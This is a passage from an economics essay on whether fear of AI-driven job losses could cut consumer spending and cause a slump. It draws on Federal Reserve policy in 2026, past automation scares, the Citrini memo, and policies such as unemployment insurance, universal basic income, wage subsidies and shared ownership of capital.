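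The Fed left the rate unchanged in October, but two officials voted for an increase. One was Lisa Cook, who had warned in February that rate cuts might not fix unemployment caused by AI. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed minutes* that nearly all officials expected another increase in December and that two raised the possibility of a half-point rise. Most feared that inflation would persist even if fuel got cheaper and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded. Revell (2026) reports in *The Fed is poised to raise rates again* that by 7 December inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was 3.8 per cent, against a target of 2 per cent, and that markets expected the rate to rise to between 4 and 4.25 per cent on 9 December.

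*The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* (Duprey, 2026) reports that John Williams, president of the New York Fed, named demand from AI investment as one of three causes of inflation, along with tariffs and conflicts that had raised energy prices. Data centres had driven up demand for chips, electricity and copper, and smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

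High inflation, heavy investment and rising interest rates closely resemble the early years of Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment case, but partly by coincidence. Prices rise in their model because automation lowers the demand for workers and real wages have to fall. In 2026, AI companies were competing with everyone else for chips and electricity, which can raise prices even if AI replaces no workers.

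Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, had long argued that AI would lower inflation by making the economy more productive, which could let the Fed cut rates. In a speech on 16 November, he spent more time on the risks. His vice-chair, Philip Jefferson, had said a few days earlier that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates, because firms would borrow more to invest. Both could be right, since lower inflation can reduce the nominal interest rate even as stronger investment raises the natural real rate.

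Warsh described three scenarios, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best scenario, AI raises productivity, workers and owners share the gains, and unemployment stays low. In the second, the economy grows quickly but automation pushes unemployment above its full-employment level. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and the economy slows.

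None of the three scenarios starts with workers who cut their spending because they expect AI to succeed, though the Fed hasn't necessarily ruled this out. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Warsh called his examples "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that many others were possible. But a central bank watching for mass layoffs or a stock-market crash could be slow to recognise a spending shortfall that began with falling car sales.

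### How far the Fed could cut

When inflation is 3.8 per cent, slightly more cautious spending by households would at first help the Fed by lowering inflation. If demand fell by a third of a per cent of GDP, the Fed could respond by skipping a planned rate increase. Demand would have to fall much further before the Fed needed to cut rates.

If the Fed did need to cut rates, it could cut by about 3.9 percentage points before reaching zero, or slightly more after a December increase. That is more than twice the room it had in early 2020, when the rate started at about 1.6 per cent. In the two recessions before that, it cut by more, from 6.5 to 1 per cent between 2001 and 2003 and from 5.25 per cent to almost zero in 2007 and 2008.

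The Fed has less room to cut interest rates after allowing for inflation. In late 2026, the interest rate was 3.9 per cent and inflation was 3.8 per cent, so the real rate was only about 0.1 per cent. Inflation would probably fall in a slump. If it fell to 2 per cent, cutting the interest rate to zero would bring the real rate to −2 per cent, only 2.1 points lower. However, people deciding whether to borrow care about future inflation. If they already expected inflation of 2.5 per cent, the real rate they faced was 1.4 per cent, and the Fed could lower it by 3.4 points to reach the same −2 per cent.

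Economists disagree about how much spending responds to interest rates. Suppose that lowering the real rate by one point raises output by half a per cent after a year or two. The Fed could then add between 1 and 1.7 per cent to output:

| Total fall in output before the Fed responds | Cut in the real rate needed | Available if people had expected 3.8% inflation | Available if they had expected 2.5% |
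|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1.4 points | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 1.25% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 2% | 4 points | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |

On these assumptions, ordinary rate cuts could offset the smaller shortfalls in the earlier illustration, but not one large enough to cancel a year's growth. The Fed could also buy long-term bonds or promise to keep rates low, as it did after 2008, but the effects are harder to predict.

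Mortgage rates had passed 7 per cent and home sales had fallen sharply, so lower interest rates could bring back buyers who had been waiting for cheaper mortgages. Williams described a "two-track" economy, in which AI investment and wealthier households were driving growth while housing and other construction weakened. A rate cut could help housing and construction, as long as buyers weren't too worried about their jobs to take out a 30-year loan. The programmer, for example, might not buy a house at any mortgage rate if she thought she could lose her income in 2032.

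Timing would be a bigger problem for the Fed than room to cut rates. Rate cuts take a year or more to have their full effect, and in the first months of a fear-driven slump the Fed would see weak car sales alongside inflation well above its target. It might reasonably wait, especially if tariffs or energy prices were keeping inflation up. It might not get a clear warning from the labour market either. Chen points out that a hiring freeze probably comes before layoffs and is the hardest change to detect, because nobody loses a job when a firm stops hiring.

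Waiting would matter most if the loop were strong. If the Fed waited a year and people responded like the Norwegian engineers, the initial fall of a third of a per cent could grow towards 1.25 per cent before cheaper loans reached anyone. That would justify the worry of the mechanic who started saving because nobody was hiring.

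## Earlier automation scares and what happened to spending

The mechanic started saving because garages had stopped hiring. Shiller thinks that a frightening story about machines could also make the mechanic save, and that such stories have made American recessions worse before. Americans have been through several waves of fear about machines and jobs since the 1920s. To judge each wave, it helps to ask how many people were afraid, whether they cut their spending before jobs disappeared, and whether something else explains the cut.

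### Machines and the Great Depression

On 26 February 1928, the New York Times ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands". According to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*, the article argued that Americans could now make more than they could consume, and that employment was suffering. *Unemployment in the United States*, a text from the period, describes losing a job as "the shadow of the great fear" behind workers' thinking. Losing a trade was worse, because a craftsman replaced by a machine lost the value of a skill he had spent a lifetime building, and programmers now have much the same worry.

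We don't know how many people shared this fear, since national opinion polls only began in the mid-1930s. Shiller instead counts newspaper articles containing the phrase "technological unemployment". Their share began to rise in 1929, according to Business Insider, and he credits Stuart Chase's book *Men and Machines* with popularising the idea. The count is a rough guide at best, because it includes articles about weavers who had already lost their jobs as well as articles about jobs that might go in ten years. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) reports that even economists have used the term in different ways.

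Much of the argument during the Depression was about automation that had already happened, and it didn't depend on people saving out of fear. In 1933, Albert Einstein blamed the Depression largely on machines, in a passage Shiller showed in a lecture at the LSE (2019). Einstein reasoned that people who had lost their jobs to machines could buy less. Economists argued over whether displaced workers would find new jobs, either because cheaper goods left buyers with money for other things or because wages would fall until firms hired again. According to a history that EconoSpeak (2014) quotes, they came to agree that nothing in the economy guaranteed new jobs for these workers.

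The best evidence that people cut spending out of fear comes from the economic historian Christina Romer. The recession began in August 1929, after the Fed had tightened credit and before share prices crashed in October. In the six months after the crash, car registrations and department-store sales fell sharply. Sales at five-and-ten-cent stores fell only slightly, and grocery sales rose, according to an IMF account of one of her seminars (2002).

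Romer argues that wild swings in share prices left people unsure what they would earn, so they put off large purchases but kept making small ones. If they had simply become poorer, they would probably have cut back on food as well. They don't seem to have expected a slump, since neither newspapers nor professional forecasters were especially gloomy at that stage.

Lost wealth is a weaker explanation. *Back from the Brink* (Romer 2009) puts the fall in household wealth during 1929 at 3 per cent, because shares had risen a lot before they crashed and house prices barely moved. If households' wealth was five times their annual spending, and they cut spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lost, their spending would have fallen by less than half a per cent.

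Her statistical results are less certain than the shopping figures. She assumed that consumers react to share prices within three months. Other economists who allowed a year or more got the opposite result, that lost wealth mattered and uncertainty did not. Earlier economists also disagreed about how much the crash mattered. In comments reprinted in the Boston Fed's *The Economic Impact*, Milton Friedman says it was not a major factor in how bad the Depression became, while John Kenneth Galbraith says it badly depressed consumer spending.

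Shiller relies on Romer's work in his 2026 essay and calls it "seminal", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Nobel laureate economist Robert Shiller* (2026). Her work supports part of his argument, since people who still had jobs seem to have stopped buying cars out of uncertainty. But the uncertainty she describes came from the stock market. The Times warned about machines in February 1928, and the economy grew for another 18 months.

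Fear of any kind also explains only the first year or so of the Depression. Banks began to fail in large numbers in late 1930, and the Fed did little to stop the failures. The money supply fell by more than 10 per cent in 1931, and the Fed raised its discount rate by two percentage points that October. In 1932 Congress raised taxes by nearly 2 per cent of GDP. By 1933 output had fallen by 27 per cent and a quarter of workers were unemployed. Romer blames these later losses mostly on policy.

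Machines don't explain them well either. In notes on Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate, reproduced by Econlib, the president of the car workers' union says that car industry productivity rose by 134 per cent between 1923 and 1939, but output rose by 212 per cent, so employment went up by about 30 per cent. The wider debate faded when the Second World War brought full employment.

### The "automation recession" and the 1960s

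The next American scare came with a recession that lasted from August 1957 to April 1958. Journalists called it the "Automation Recession" and blamed factory machines. Roytburg notes in her summary of Shiller's essay that later accounts treat it as an ordinary dip. Shiller thinks fear of automation may have contributed to this recession and the next one, in 1960–61.

There is little evidence that fear of automation caused the 1957 recession. The Fed had been raising interest rates to slow inflation, which would have hurt sales of cars and machinery whether or not anybody was afraid of automation. It then cut its discount rate from 3.5 to 1.75 per cent between November 1957 and April 1958, and the recession ended even though the machines were still in the factories. If workers had been saving more because of the machines, ordinary rate cuts were enough to make up for it. We also can't tell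 from newspaper articles whether workers cut back before or after the layoffs started.

The fear outlasted both recessions. Unemployment reached about 7 per cent in 1961 and stayed above 5 per cent for three more years. President Kennedy said the major challenge of the decade was to keep people in work while automation was replacing workers. In 1964 Congress set up a national commission on technology and automation to investigate.

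Congress also passed a large tax cut in 1964. Consumer spending, after inflation, grew by about 6 per cent that year and by about the same in 1965. Unemployment was below 4 per cent when the commission reported in February 1966. The commission concluded that technology had influenced which workers lost their jobs, but that total demand mattered far more for how many were out of work and for how long.

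This case fits poorly with the claim that expecting automation can cause a recession. Fear of automation was serious enough for Congress to order an inquiry, but it didn't stop a boom in which households went on a spending spree. Perhaps most of them thought the machines would take somebody else's job, as most workers in the Boston Fed's survey seem to think about AI. Or perhaps they were worried, but the tax cut had a larger effect on their spending.

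### After the 47 per cent estimate

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, possibly within a decade or two. They were estimating what computers might technically be able to do, but newspapers repeated the figure for years, often as if it were a forecast of unemployment.

American unemployment then fell from about 7 per cent in late 2013 to 3.5 per cent in late 2019, and consumer spending grew every year. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (2017), a think tank arguing against alarm, calculated that over a 20-year period American occupations grew and shrank at only 38 per cent of their 1950–2000 rate. Most of those 20 years came before the estimate, so the figure shows that the labour market was unusually calm when the scare began, but it shows little about what happened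 afterwards.

Shiller says this wave peaked around 2016 without damaging the economy, according to a Cato Institute review of his book *Narrative Economics*. He told Business Insider that articles mentioning "artificial intelligence" had become far more common than articles about technological unemployment ever were, but that this "still hasn't scared people so much so far, it seems." People can read a great deal about a threat without changing what they buy, which is a problem for any argument that relies on article counts to measure fear.

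### Does the story come before the slump?

Shiller compares the spread of a story to the spread of a disease, using a model from 1927. Some people are telling the story (a share I of the population) and some have yet to hear it (a share S). Each day:

New tellers = c × S × I

Tellers who lose interest = r × I

Here c is how contagious the story is, r is how quickly people tire of it, and S is the share of the population that hasn't heard it. The number of people telling the story grows as long as c × S is greater than r. If c is 0.4 and r is 0.2, that number grows until half the population has heard the story and then declines.

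A slump could easily change these numbers. If layoffs keep people talking about machines, so that they tire of the subject half as quickly, r falls to 0.1 and the story keeps growing until three-quarters of people have heard it. A graph of newspaper articles would then show a bigger wave of fear during a recession, even if the fear had no effect on spending.

Shiller (2019) himself writes that the story about machines was "particularly contagious during economic depressions when many were unemployed." The Cato review argues that causality can run both ways and that one can always find a story to fit an event, and it quotes Shiller's admission that "we can give no final proof of causality."

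One rough check is to look at what the economy was doing when each fear was prominent, and what it did next.

| Fear prominent | The economy at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1928 | Growing | 18 more months of growth, then recession |
| 1933 | In depression | Four years of fast recovery |
| 1957–58 | In recession | Recovery from spring 1958 |
| 1964 | Growing | Unemployment below 4 per cent by early 1966 |
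| 2013–16 | Growing | Growth until the pandemic in 2020 |

In two of the five cases, the economy was already in a slump when the fear arose. In the other three, the fear arose during an expansion, as it has in 2026, and only one of those expansions ended in a recession within two years. Five cases are too few to settle much, and someone else might pick different dates. But if fear of automation regularly caused recessions, we would expect more of these expansions to have ended that way.

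Shiller's 2019 claim was more modest and easier to defend. He told Business Insider that if the next recession raised unemployment a lot, people might start to blame technology, fear for their careers and spend less, which would make the recession worse. This requires fear only to amplify a recession, as the feedback does in Ravn and Sterk's model. A pandemic caused the next recession, so it wasn't much of a test of his claim.

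By June 2026 he was worried that fear could start the trouble. He accepts that the job market had slowed for many reasons, but cites reports that fear of AI was "worsening the freeze". He also notes that, unlike in earlier waves, the people building the technology are the ones spreading the story. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expected most white-collar work to be automated within 12 to 18 months. Both have since retreated from those dates, according to Roytburg.

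Fear of this kind is common. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. But the question, like those in some of the earlier surveys, was about jobs in the country as a whole.

Shiller cites research on a calming radio talk President Roosevelt gave in 1935, which found that spending rose more in cities where more people could hear it. Comparing cities is much better evidence than counting articles, because the whole country was in the same depression. Together with the study of false unemployment highs by Garmaise and colleagues, this research makes a decent case that words alone can change what people spend. But neither study is about automation, and neither shows talk alone causing a recession.

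### The dot-com boom

In the late 1990s, the news about technology was mostly good. People expected the internet to make companies far more productive, and share prices soared. Firms spent heavily on computers, software and fibre-optic cable, and households spent freely too, before anyone knew how large the productivity gains would be. The research on productivity news would predict this spending.

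Investors then lost faith, and technology shares began to collapse in March 2000. A recession followed from March to November 2001. Business investment fell in both 2001 and 2002 because firms had more equipment than they could use, but consumer spending grew in 2001. When carmakers offered interest-free loans that autumn, Americans bought cars in huge numbers, almost the opposite of what they did after the 1929 crash.

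Shiller's book includes 2000–01 among the recessions that fear of automation may have made worse. I find this the least convincing of his examples. If workers had been saving because they feared machines, consumption should have been the weak part of the economy, and car sales the weakest part of consumption. Instead, investment fell because people had come to expect less from the technology, as they would in the AI bust described earlier.

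### The Citrini memo

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published the most widely read version of the story so far, a fictional memo written with the investor Alap Shah. The memo describes events up to June 2028, by which time unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak.

Most of the memo's timetable hasn't happened yet. In it, white-collar layoffs begin in early 2026 and at first raise profits and share prices. Job openings fall that autumn. By February 2027, professionals who still have jobs are saving more. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and new claims for unemployment benefit jump to 487,000 in the third. Software companies then default on their debts, and lenders begin to doubt whether people who had always been safe borrowers can repay their mortgages.

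In the memo's scenario, spending weakens after layoffs begin but before mass unemployment shows up in the data. Citrini Research doesn't say how much of the drop in spending comes from people who are frightened but still employed, but its figures allow a rough estimate. White-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of discretionary spending, such as holidays and restaurants, and in the scenario a 2 per cent fall in white-collar jobs reduces that spending by 3 to 4 per cent.

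If 2 per cent of those workers lost their jobs and gave up *all* discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 per cent (0.02 × 75). The fall in the memo is larger. The people who lost their jobs may have been spending at least twice as much as the average white-collar worker, which the memo hints at when it says the losses are concentrated among high earners. Otherwise, workers who kept their jobs must have cut back by about 2 to 3.4 per cent. In that case, half or more of the fall is an anticipation effect, even though the scenario is supposed to be about layoffs.

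On the Monday after the memo was published, the Dow Jones index fell by 821 points, or less than 2 per cent. Linas's newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reports that IBM lost nearly 13 per cent, the investment firm KKR 9 per cent and the delivery company DoorDash 6.6 per cent, and that the memo received 16 million views on X. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

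The memo was probably only part of the reason the shares fell. It describes the ruin of DoorDash's business and a fall in KKR's shares, but it never mentions IBM, which fell the most of the three. The direct effect on households would have been small in any case. If all American shares had permanently lost 2 per cent of their value, and households had cut spending by the usual 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumer spending would have fallen by about 0.2 per cent.

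Economists found the memo less convincing than investors did. The trading firm Citadel Securities said it ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Noah Smith's complaint about the missing model and Paul Krugman's point about falling prices both apply to the memo's most alarming-sounding idea, "Ghost GDP", or output that never circulates through the real economy because machines don't buy anything.

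When machines replace workers, the machines' owners can spend the money that used to go to wages. The memo gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers receive $30 million less. Of that, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, which pay engineers and builders, and $15 million stays with the company, which can pass it on to shareholders or cut its prices. Whether total spending falls depends on how much of the $30 million these other people spend, which the memo doesn't discuss.

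The memo is on firmer ground when it doubts, as Lisa Cook does, that rate cuts can fix unemployment caused by AI.

Unemployment was 4.3 per cent in June, according to Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, and around 4 per cent in the autumn. Output and consumer spending both grew quickly in the third quarter. Millions of people had read in February that professionals would soon be saving desperately, but seven months later total spending showed no sign of this. The flat figures for September and October are closer to what the memo described, though high prices are a simpler explanation.

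The Citrini Research memo has not been refuted. Its scenario also includes a boom in 2026, with fast nominal GDP growth and an unemployment rate that still looks fine at the end of the year, so both Citrini Research and its critics would have expected strong growth in the third quarter. Weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI fits the memo a little better than it fits the critics' view.

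Actual interest rates have clearly diverged from those in the memo. In the memo, investors are the first to expect the fall in consumption, and the yield on ten-year government bonds starts falling in late 2026, from 4.3 per cent towards 3.2 per cent. In reality, the Fed was raising rates in late 2026 because demand was too strong.

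## How unemployment benefits and universal payments change the outcome

The professionals in the Citrini memo save because they would have to live on their savings if they lost their jobs. Unemployment benefits, or a regular payment to everyone, would give them less reason to save. How much less depends on who receives the money, who pays for it and whether workers expect to get it.

The household with the one-in-five risk shows the difference. It earns 100 now and might earn only 40 later, so it spends 89.4 now. Suppose the government promises 30 to anyone who loses their job, which raises income after a job loss from 40 to 70. If owners of capital pay for this, the household should choose its spending, c, so that:

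1/c = 0.8/(200 − c) + 0.2/(170 − c)

The household spends about 96.1. If workers who keep their jobs pay for the benefit instead, each gives up 7.5, because four of them support each person who loses a job. The household then spends 93.5.

| Promised payment | Who pays | Later income with the job | Later income without it | Spending now | Cut due to precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 40 | 89.4 | 4.6 |
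| 30 after a job loss | Owners | 100 | 70 | 96.1 | 0.9 |
| 30 after a job loss | Workers who keep their jobs | 92.5 | 70 | 93.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 to everyone | Owners | 106 | 46 | 92.6 | 4.4 |

Insurance that workers pay for themselves removes almost all of the precautionary saving. But workers still expect to earn 88 later on average, so each household spends less than 100. Only money from outside the group of workers can make up for that expected loss. Owners who provide it might cut their own spending. If they spread the cost of 6 per household over both periods, they spend 3 less now, but total spending is still 3.7 higher than without the benefit.

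Paying 6 to everyone costs owners the same amount but barely reduces precautionary saving, because most of the money goes to people who still have jobs.

### What unemployment insurance has done

Eric Engen and Jonathan Gruber (2001) compared American workers who were entitled to different levels of unemployment benefits. They estimated that halving the benefits would raise workers' financial assets by 14 per cent, so people seem to save less when benefits are higher. But that increase came to only $241 for the average worker. More generous benefits might therefore free up very little money for new cars, at least among workers with few savings.

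In Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis's (2016) model of the American economy, taxes and benefits that adjust automatically in a downturn steadied consumption but did little to steady output. They mattered more when interest rates were stuck at zero. In late 2026 the Fed had room to cut rates by nearly four percentage points, so benefits would help most if it used up that room or cut rates too late.

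In spring 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and most eligible workers could receive more than they had earned before. Peter Ganong and colleagues found in bank records that the extra money raised recipients' spending a lot and only slightly slowed their return to work. This is strong evidence that benefits can keep people spending after a layoff. It doesn't show that people who still had jobs became less worried and spent more, which is what the programmer would have to do.

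### When the loss outlasts the benefit

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. At $500 a week, that comes to at most $13,000. The programmer fears a pay cut that would cost her $450,000 over 15 years. If she moved straight into a lower-paid job, she might get no benefits.

The two-period household has the same problem. Suppose each period lasts ten years and the benefit replaces all of the lost income, but only for six months. Income in the bad case rises from 40 to 43, and the household spends 90.2 now instead of 89.4.

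Short-term benefits do more to ease the fear of a slow job search. If the programmer needed four months to find new work, she would lose about $33,000 in pay, and benefits would replace roughly a quarter of it. Benefits would therefore weaken the loop in Ravn and Sterk's model, in which people save because firms have stopped hiring, more than they would ease her fears about 2032.

Wage insurance would address her fear better because it pays part of the difference between a worker's old salary and her new one. If it covered half of her $30,000 annual loss for all 15 years, her expected loss would halve, and she would cut her spending by about $1,400 a year instead of $2,800, not counting any extra saving as a precaution. If it stopped after two years, she would get only $30,000 in total. A 15-year scheme would be expensive, and it would give her less reason to look for better pay.

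### The same floor for everybody

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could insure the household exactly as well as the benefit that workers pay for. Suppose the government taxes all later income at 62.5 per cent and pays everyone 55. People who keep their jobs have 37.5 + 55 = 92.5, and people who lose them have 15 + 55 = 70, as before. The household again spends 93.5 now.

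On paper, this costs 55 per household instead of 6. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* (Chang, Han and Kim, 2024) proves that with a flat tax, a government can always copy a UBI with a smaller programme that tops up low incomes. In the paper's model of the United States, a UBI worth 20 per cent of average income costs 15.4 per cent of GDP, and the equivalent top-up costs 3.8 per cent. Most of the difference is money that the government takes from people and gives back to them, so a UBI's budget is a poor guide to how much it would change people's spending.

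A UBI like this would reduce the programmer's financial risk without making her richer. It would pay her about $17,600 a year, which is 20 per cent of average American income. If we treat her $100,000 as taxable, she would pay $20,000 in tax, for a net loss of $2,400 a year. If her pay fell to $70,000, she would have a net gain of $3,600. The difference between her income in the good and bad outcomes would shrink from $30,000 to $24,000.

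People who feel safer save less. In Chang and colleagues' model, lower saving and higher taxes eventually reduce capital by 22 per cent, hours worked by 10 per cent and output by 12 per cent, compared with an economy that has no taxes or transfers. Adding a UBI to today's system could therefore have quite different effects.

Other models reach similar conclusions. Awal and Hashmi (2025) estimate that paying Americans $10,000 a year would raise government spending by 7.8 per cent of GDP, reduce investment by entrepreneurs and lower output. *The consequences of universal basic income* also finds that a tax-funded UBI sharply reduces output and capital. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, find large losses in welfare however the government raises the money, mainly because parents change how much they invest in their children's skills. Their working paper adds that older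 people gain while younger people and future generations lose.

These are good reasons to doubt that a UBI would make a country richer in the long run, but they are much weaker evidence about recessions. In Chang and colleagues' model, everything people save becomes investment, so less saving means less equipment. In a slump, people who saved less would spend more, which would bring businesses more customers. Capital in the model falls by more than half of a year's output. If that took 20 years, household saving would be lower each year by almost 3 per cent of output, far more than the third of a per cent that worried workers might take out of spending.

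*Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income* (Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza, 2017) finds that cash payments could make the American economy grow over eight years, using a model in which extra demand can raise output. This result is more useful for an economy with idle workers and factories. The United States had unemployment of around 4 per cent and high inflation in late 2026, so the extra spending would probably have raised prices more than output.

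A UBI could increase saving if it replaced existing aid. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2021) models a reform that replaces American income support with a UBI at the same total cost. In the model, capital rises by 4 per cent and output by 3 per cent. Poor households save more because they no longer lose aid when they build up savings, and because many receive less than before. If a government made this change during a scare about AI, spending could fall further.

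In a second reform, Luduvice models a payment of $1,000 a month to each household. The government has to raise the consumption tax by 18 percentage points to pay for it, and capital and output fall. A 2024 revision of the paper reaches similar conclusions about both reforms.

### Spending a payment before it arrives

To prevent a slump that begins before automation does, a promised payment has to raise spending before it is paid. Suppose owners of capital will later fund a payment of 30 to every household, whether or not it loses its job. The household in our example would like to spend 105.2 now, more than the 100 it earns. If no bank will lend against the government's promise, it spends 100. This still reverses the whole 10.6 cut in spending, but the universal payment costs owners five times as much as the unemployment benefit.

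Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Residents know the money is coming, so they could spend it gradually instead of waiting for the payment. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2003) found that spending didn't jump when the dividend arrived, and concluded that residents weren't waiting for it. Using more detailed transaction records, Lorenz Kueng (2018) found that people spent about 25 cents of each dollar on everyday goods and services within three months of receiving it. People with high incomes and plenty of savings reacted most, so a shortage of cash can't be the main reason they waited.

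Kueng's data are better, and his result suggests that a payment promised for 2032 would do little for car sales in 2026. However, the dividend is too small to replace a salary, so his result is much better evidence of when people spend a bonus than of whether a promise of support would make them feel safe enough to stop saving.

People may also expect to pay for the money later through higher taxes. In *The Effects of Fiscal News on Household Expectations and Spending*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied about 11,000 Koreans. They gave randomly chosen participants one of five pieces of information about government debt, deficits or plans to reduce deficits, then tracked what participants actually spent.

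People who came to expect more public debt also expected higher inflation, and they spent more. If they had been worried mainly about future taxes, they should have spent less. People who came to expect healthier government finances expected faster growth but didn't measurably change their spending. A government payment funded by borrowing might therefore raise spending early, though Shim and colleagues told people about debt, not a promised payment. In late 2026, the Fed might also have responded to higher expected inflation by raising interest rates further.

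The type of tax could affect when people spend. If the programmer expected an 18-point rise in the consumption tax, she could save $7,200 by buying her $40,000 car before the increase took effect. Car sales would rise before the increase and probably fall afterwards.

A promise of future payments raises a worker's spending now only if she believes it. Suppose a politician promises her $12,000 a year for 35 years, starting five years from now. If she were certain of getting the money and expected no new taxes, she could spend $10,500 more every year, starting now. If she thought there was a one-in-ten chance of getting it, she could spend only $1,050 more. She has better reason to trust benefits that her laid-off colleagues already receive.

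### Subsidising wages

Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies, in which the government pays part of each firm's wage bill. In their model, owners of capital pay for the subsidy through a fixed tax. Workers take home a larger share of income and spend all of it, while firms' labour costs fall.

In the earlier example of an AI slump with a fixed real interest rate, output fell from 100 to 93 and workers' income from 60 to 53. Solving the equations again shows that a subsidy of about 2 per cent of wages is enough to keep everyone employed, even if the central bank does nothing. Output rises to about 107 and workers' income to about 62, while the subsidy costs owners only 1.3.

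The direction of this effect is more believable than the size of the return, which is remarkably large and depends on the same assumptions that made the slump so deep. Owners in the model barely cut their consumption when they pay more tax, and the central bank keeps interest rates unchanged as demand rises.

A subsidy has an advantage over cash payments when inflation is high. In the model, keeping everyone employed without a subsidy raises prices by about 2 per cent in the first year. A 2 per cent subsidy makes labour cheaper for firms without changing prices or workers' pay.

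The right time to start a subsidy depends on the state of the economy. At full employment, the extra spending by workers forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment. In a slump, the extra spending encourages investment because firms expect more sales. A subsidy that began in late 2026 would probably have reduced investment, but a credible promise to introduce one if wages fell could have given workers less reason to save.

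The subsidy would do more for people who expect lower pay than for people who expect to be replaced. Fornaro and Wolf assume that it is too small to change which tasks firms automate. If software could do the programmer's job for $30,000 a year, a $2,000 subsidy on her $100,000 salary wouldn't stop her employer from replacing her.

### Giving workers a share of the profits

*Universal basic capital* would give everyone a share of the income from capital, so people who lose wages to automation would gain income as owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes this and a universal basic income funded by capital taxes as the most promising ways to reduce inequality if AI can do all essential work. A fixed payment of $1,000 a month would shrink relative to a fast-growing economy, while a share of profits would grow with it.

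In the example where workers earned 60 and owners earned 40, people expected each group to earn 55 after AI arrived. If workers received one-eleventh of capital income from then on, they would get another 5 and be back at 60, so they would have no reason to cut their spending in advance. Owners would expect 50 instead of 55, so they could raise their spending now by up to 5 instead of 7.5. If they spent a fifth of that 5, total spending would rise by 1, whereas it fell by 0.75 with Imas's assumptions and no sharing.

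The dividend would also be larger if workers lost more to AI. It would pay 6 if output rose to 110 but workers' share fell to 40 per cent, compared with 3.6 if AI changed nothing. Since everybody would get a stake without saving for it, people would have less reason to race to own AI capital.

But the programmer could still lose 30 per cent of her pay while receiving the same modest dividend as a surgeon whose job is safe. She might therefore want unemployment insurance, which protects the individuals who lose their jobs, as well as shared ownership, which protects workers as a group.

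She probably couldn't use her stake to buy a car, either. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their stakes, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. A bank would be unlikely to lend against a stake she can't sell.

Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, suggests a national fund to which public companies would have to give new shares each year, equal to about 1.5 per cent of their total. The fund would own one-eleventh of those companies after six or seven years, which is about when the programmer fears her pay will be cut.

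Existing shareholders would react sooner. If shares paid out 3 per cent of their price each year, and investors learned that their stakes would shrink by 1.5 per cent a year forever, share prices would fall by about a third. That is slightly worse than the 30 per cent crash that Baker considered, which could eventually cut consumer spending by about 3 per cent. The public would gain what shareholders lost but couldn't spend most of it for years, so the plan could cause the weak demand it was meant to prevent. If the fund stopped at one-eleventh, share prices would fall by less than 9 per cent, which would be much safer.

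The table compares the policies, using the costs from the examples.

| Policy | Cost | When it helps | Effect on saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | 6 per household | Soon after a job loss, usually for months | Falls most among people who fear a gap between jobs |
| UBI with the same floor | 55 per household, most of it returned to taxpayers | From the first payment, or earlier if people trust it | Usually falls, but can rise if it replaces existing aid |
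| Wage subsidy | About 1.2% of output | From the next payday | Falls among people who fear lower pay |
| Shared ownership | One-eleventh of capital income | After several years | Falls if people fear lower wages in general |

### Why firms might automate just as much

A universal basic income might keep customers spending without leading any firm to retain its workers. This happens in the Layoff Trap model, where seven firms automate 65 per cent of jobs even though automating 35 per cent would be best for them as a group.

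Suppose everyone who started out working in the industry receives $10,000 and spends half of it on the industry's products. The industry then sells $5,000 more per person whether or not a firm automates its next job. The firm still saves $70,000 by automating that job and loses only $5,000 of its own sales, so it automates as much as before.

A tax on profits doesn't help either, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm does. Sharing profits with workers helps a little, since they spend some of the money in the industry. But even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate about 61 per cent of jobs. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because each $100 it gave away would bring back only about $7 in sales.

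Payments that go only to displaced workers have a different effect, because they reduce the sales lost with each automated job. If they replaced 60 per cent of lost income instead of 30, each automated job would cost the industry $20,000 in sales instead of $35,000. Firms would then automate slightly more, about 67 per cent of jobs, but the best joint rate would rise to 50 per cent. Even with more jobs automated, the total loss of sales would be about 40 per cent smaller.

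A tax on each automated job does change the firm's decision. The right amount is the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals:

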